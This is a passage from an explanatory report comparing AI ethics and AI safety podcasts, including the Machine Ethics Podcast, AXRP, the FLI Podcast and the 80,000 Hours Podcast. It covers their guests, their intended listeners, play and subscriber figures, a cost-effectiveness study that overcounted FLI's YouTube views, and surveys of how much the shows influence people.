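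Doyle-Burke also wanted the show to separate hype from what AI could really do. He was interested in why people told stories about killer robots when the technology was nowhere near that point. He thought engineers already knew how to ask "how?", and the social sciences could help them ask "why?". Byford agreed, and said any design process should start with "why?".

Smith's November episode returned to the word "radical" and covered the responsibility of technologists, robot rights and creativity. According to its description, the show is partly about "the relationship between the humanities and machine learning".

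Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney host *The Good Robot*, a podcast about feminism and technology. Doyle-Burke and Smith interviewed them in 2021 for an introduction to feminist AI. Byford interviewed them in April 2024 for a broader conversation about whether good technology is possible. They discussed the politics of technology, the weakening of regulation, and what feminism, Aboriginal studies and mixed-race studies could offer AI developers.

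Some of these interviews are exchanges. Byford called his filmed conversation with Alex Tsakiris in September 2024 a "podcast swap". They went well beyond the usual AI ethics topics, discussing chess programs, the nature of truth, free will and ESP. In April 2025, he spoke to Pinar Guvenc, who hosts *What's Wrong With*, about co-design, in which designers work with the people affected by what they make. Byford has also been a guest on the podcast from Sour, Guvenc's design studio.

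### How much contact do shared guests show?

A shared guest shows that two hosts were interested in the same person, but not that the hosts know each other, that their listeners overlap or that the guest changed anybody's mind. Some overlaps also reflect connections that long predate the podcasts. Anthony Aguirre has been on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Filan, Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were all doctoral students at Berkeley.

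Shows with few guests in common can also cover the same subjects. Byford has discussed the dangers of advanced AI with Robert Miles and James Barrat, neither of whom has been on AXRP. Filan mostly interviews researchers about their own work, so a science communicator like Miles or a popular author like Barrat would be an unusual guest for him. FLI has invited people who work on the present-day effects of AI, such as Claire Boine, but they are not people Byford has interviewed.

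The podcast exchanges are probably better evidence of contact, because the two hosts have to talk to each other and each can introduce the other's show to new listeners. Byford's exchanges have mainly been with people interested in ethics, design and culture. None of the hosts of AXRP, the FLI Podcast or the 80,000 Hours Podcast is on his guest list, and he is not on AXRP's.

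## Who listens, and how many people?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast almost certainly has far more listeners than the Machine Ethics Podcast or AXRP. Nobody has published figures that show which of those two has the larger audience.

### Intended listeners

Byford makes the Machine Ethics Podcast for both the public and practitioners, and he sometimes plans an episode for just one group. *AI 101 with Greg Edwards* (Byford and Edwards, 2018) explains machine learning to people who have heard about AI in the media or at work. Byford wanted these listeners to be able to discuss it in the pub. He was pretty sure they already knew that Excel was spreadsheet software, and said so when Edwards explained it.

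Other episodes are harder to follow. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, Byford and Semler (2026) discuss whether a machine would have to be conscious to act morally. Byford began with a question that ranged from superintelligence to sentience, then admitted that he was not "bringing people along". Airia, which sponsored the episode, sells an AI platform for workplaces, so it presumably expects some listeners to use AI in their jobs.

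AXRP suits people who already follow safety research, since Filan mostly talks to researchers about their papers. The 80,000 Hours Podcast is for people choosing careers and, increasingly, people who have to make decisions about AI in their current jobs. One listener doubted that the second group would listen and worried that the show was "preaching to various existing choirs".

The Future of Life Institute has said more about its podcast guests than about its listeners. When Perry launched the AI Alignment Podcast, the institute said the guests would be technical and non-technical researchers from fields ranging from machine learning to psychology. Doyle-Burke started Radical AI after finding other AI ethics podcasts hard to follow, so he presumably intended it for newcomers.

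### Plays on the Machine Ethics Podcast's website

Byford shows a running total of "website plays & downloads" for each episode. In a sample of seven episodes taken in July and August 2026, Byford, Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* (2017) had by far the highest total, 4,014. The sample also includes two interviews, Byford and Raper's *Moral Machines with Rebecca Raper* (2020) and *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (2026).

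| Episode | Released | Total read | Plays and downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, Byford and colleagues | October 2017 | August 2026 | 4,014 | 38 |
| 18, Byford and Edwards | March 2018 | July 2026 | 952 | 10 |
| 44, Byford and Raper | August 2020 | August 2026 | 632 | 9 |
| 47, Byford and Gunkel | October 2020 | July 2026 | 741 | 11 |
| 108, Byford and Semler | February 2026 | August 2026 | 277 | 46 |
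| 109, Byford and Barrat | March 2026 | July 2026 | 239 | 60 |
| 112, Byford and Raper | June 2026 | August 2026 | 178 | 89 |

Older episodes have had years to collect plays, so the totals make the show appear to be shrinking. The monthly averages are just as misleading. People tend to play an episode soon after it comes out, so its average falls as it ages, which makes the show appear to be growing fast. Raper's second interview had 178 plays and downloads after two months, more than a quarter of her first interview's total after six years. A fair test would compare episodes at the same age, say 30 days after release, but that isn't possible with Byford's running totals.

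Episode 15 also skews the mean. The seven episodes have a mean of about 1,005 plays and downloads but a median of 632, and episode 15 accounts for 57% of the total. The Andersons helped establish machine ethics as a field, and the episode's title contains the field's name, so people searching for the term may find it. Automated downloads could also have inflated its count. The episode's page has no information that confirms either explanation.

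The totals probably leave out people who listen in apps. The feed that apps use to fetch the Machine Ethics Podcast links straight to the audio files, so an app can play an episode without opening its web page. But Byford hosts those files on his own website, which could in principle count every request for them, and he doesn't explain how he calculates the totals. If app listening is missing, the audience could be much larger, since the podcast's homepage has a call to subscribe through services such as Spotify and YouTube. The number of plays may also differ from the number of listeners, because someone who gives up after a minute may count once, and someone who plays an episode and then downloads it may count twice.

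### Subscribers and followers

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours reported about 127,000 subscribers to its podcast across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, and it doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. This total may count people twice if they subscribe on two of those platforms, and it leaves out people who use other apps. Many subscribers to any podcast also skip most of its episodes.

A separate review by 80,000 Hours covers the whole organisation. People spent 30% more hours with its material in 2024 than in 2022, and more than twice as many hours in the first part of 2025 as in all of 2024. Most of the 2025 growth came from video, but the podcast doesn't account for all of that growth because 80,000 Hours also runs a video channel, *AI in Context*.

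Filan does not say how many people listen to AXRP. On his page about supporting the show, he says its audience is "small enough" that a single listener's comments can help him improve the show. In June 2023, he invited listeners to take a short survey about where they were in their careers and how the show could serve them better. He does not appear to have published the results.

Some podcast apps show their own figures, but these can't rank the shows because the order depends on which figure is used. On Castbox in early 2026, the Machine Ethics Podcast had about four times as many subscribers as AXRP (335 to 82) but only slightly more plays (1,942 to 1,733). Castbox listed 109 episodes of the Machine Ethics Podcast and 60 of AXRP, so AXRP had more plays per episode, about 29 compared with 18.

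Each app also has only a small share of a show's audience, and that share may differ from show to show. Wiblin and Rodriguez's show had 925 followers on Podbean in early 2026, less than 1% of the number that 80,000 Hours reported on the three bigger platforms. The first episode of the AI Alignment Podcast had 72 plays on another platform, Zencastr, after seven years.

### The FLI Podcast's 17 million views

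A study for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, gave the FLI Podcast far too many views in September 2025. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted to compare how much useful attention different channels get for their money. He started with the time people spend watching:

Viewer minutes = views × video length × share of the video watched

Abramovitch then multiplied viewer minutes by three scores. The first measures the audience's influence, with an average person set at 1. The second measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average AI safety video by Robert Miles. The third, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. He divided the result by cost to get "quality-adjusted" viewer minutes per dollar. The scores are partly subjective, and Abramovitch invited readers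 to substitute their own.

The study credited the FLI Podcast with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. A commenter pointed out that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views were for three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast's own playlist had about 1 million. If the $500,000 covered only the podcast, the study compared the whole channel's views with the cost of one part of it. The commenter makes AI safety videos and was unhappy with his own score, but he showed how he reached his figures. The study's author agreed that he had counted the whole channel and said he was still waiting for FLI's data.

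The view count was about 17 times too high, but the viewer minutes were probably overstated by a smaller factor, because podcast episodes are long. If the three videos average ten minutes, the podcast episodes average an hour, and people watch a third of each, then 12 million video views come to about 40 million minutes and 1 million podcast views to about 20 million. The podcast would then account for a thirteenth of the combined views but a third of the minutes.

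The commenter also thought 33% was much too high for podcasts. Abramovitch had based it on conversations with creators and used it when he lacked their data. He had guessed 50% for a channel of short documentaries before its maker told him 30–35% was more realistic. The commenter's own most-viewed podcasts averaged 12%, compared with about 40% for a good 12-minute video. At 12%, the podcast's 20 million minutes in the example above would fall to about 7 million.

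The commenter is probably right that people watch a smaller share of a long podcast than of a short video, but his 12% figure comes from one person's channel. A low percentage also doesn't mean that viewers leave quickly, since 12% of a two-hour interview is about 14 minutes, while 40% of a 12-minute video is less than five.

YouTube figures for podcasts in general have two other problems. Some podcasters pay to promote their videos, which adds views from people who may not be very interested. The figures also leave out people who listen elsewhere. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, suggested to Abramovitch that his audio version gets more engagement than his videos.

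### Influence

A podcast with a small audience can still change what some of its listeners do with their lives. The best evidence of this for any of the five shows comes from a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asked people what had led them to take an interest in work on global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours reports that, of the respondents who said it had significantly influenced them, 45% named its podcast as an important part of that influence. It also reports that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, the podcast scored about the same as the movement's main conferences for helping people have an impact.

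Those are impressive results for a podcast, but the 45% is a share of people whom 80,000 Hours had already influenced, and most listeners may have changed nothing. The survey also relied on self-reports. Someone who read the 80,000 Hours website, spoke to an adviser there and listened to the podcast may not know which mattered most, or whether they would have ended up in the same job anyway. In 2023 the podcast still covered a wide range of subjects, so the result may not hold for a show that is mostly about AI.

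To measure how useful AXRP is, Filan ran a separate survey asking people interested in AI alignment to rate courses, books, podcasts and other resources from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). He got many other people to promote it so that respondents wouldn't favor his show. The 80,000 Hours Podcast and AXRP both averaged 2.6 among people who knew them. But Filan's totals imply that about 64 of the 99 people who rated anything had spent at least half an hour on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, nearly three times the roughly 23 who had done so with AXRP.

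Respondents who were professional alignment researchers were much more likely to recommend AXRP to a colleague than to a newcomer. On a scale where 4 meant they were at least 80% likely to recommend it, AXRP scored 3.3 for colleagues and 1.9 for newcomers, while the 80,000 Hours Podcast scored 3.1 for newcomers. Filan was a bit disappointed, because he had hoped to help people get into unfamiliar research. Only about eight of these professionals had rated AXRP's usefulness, so the exact scores don't mean much, but the gap fits a show that spends two hours on a technical paper.

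Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of listeners to Byford's podcast or Radical AI. The podcasts may have changed how some people design or buy AI systems, but play counts can't measure that.

### Where listeners find the shows

The Machine Ethics Podcast reaches some people through AIhub, a website from the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. AIhub's *The Machine Ethics Podcast* lists 30 posts about the show on its first page alone. AIhub doesn't carry every episode, and it can be slow to post the ones it does. *Safe and moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (2026) appeared there on 6 August, two months after Byford released the interview. AIhub has also republished Radical AI, so someone browsing the site for AI news could come across either show without looking for a podcast.

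Listeners may also find one podcast through another. In *Special edition*, a page of notes on his bonus episodes, Byford says he recommended other AI podcasts in one of them. Jess Smith of Radical AI is among the people who answer the question "What is AI?" in the same episode.

People looking for podcasts on AI safety get different recommendations. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the subject, lists the FLI Podcast, AXRP and the AI episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast among shows with many episodes on AI safety or alignment. AISafety.com's *Media channels*, last updated in March 2026, includes the same three. Neither list mentions the Machine Ethics Podcast or Radical AI.

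The omission is understandable, given how few of Byford's episodes are about safety. But AISafety.info has a second list, for podcasts that cover AI safety only some of the time, and his interviews with Barrat and Miles seem to qualify the show for it. The list's compilers may not have heard of the show. AISafety.com calls Miles's YouTube channel the most popular in AI safety education but doesn't link to his conversation with Byford.
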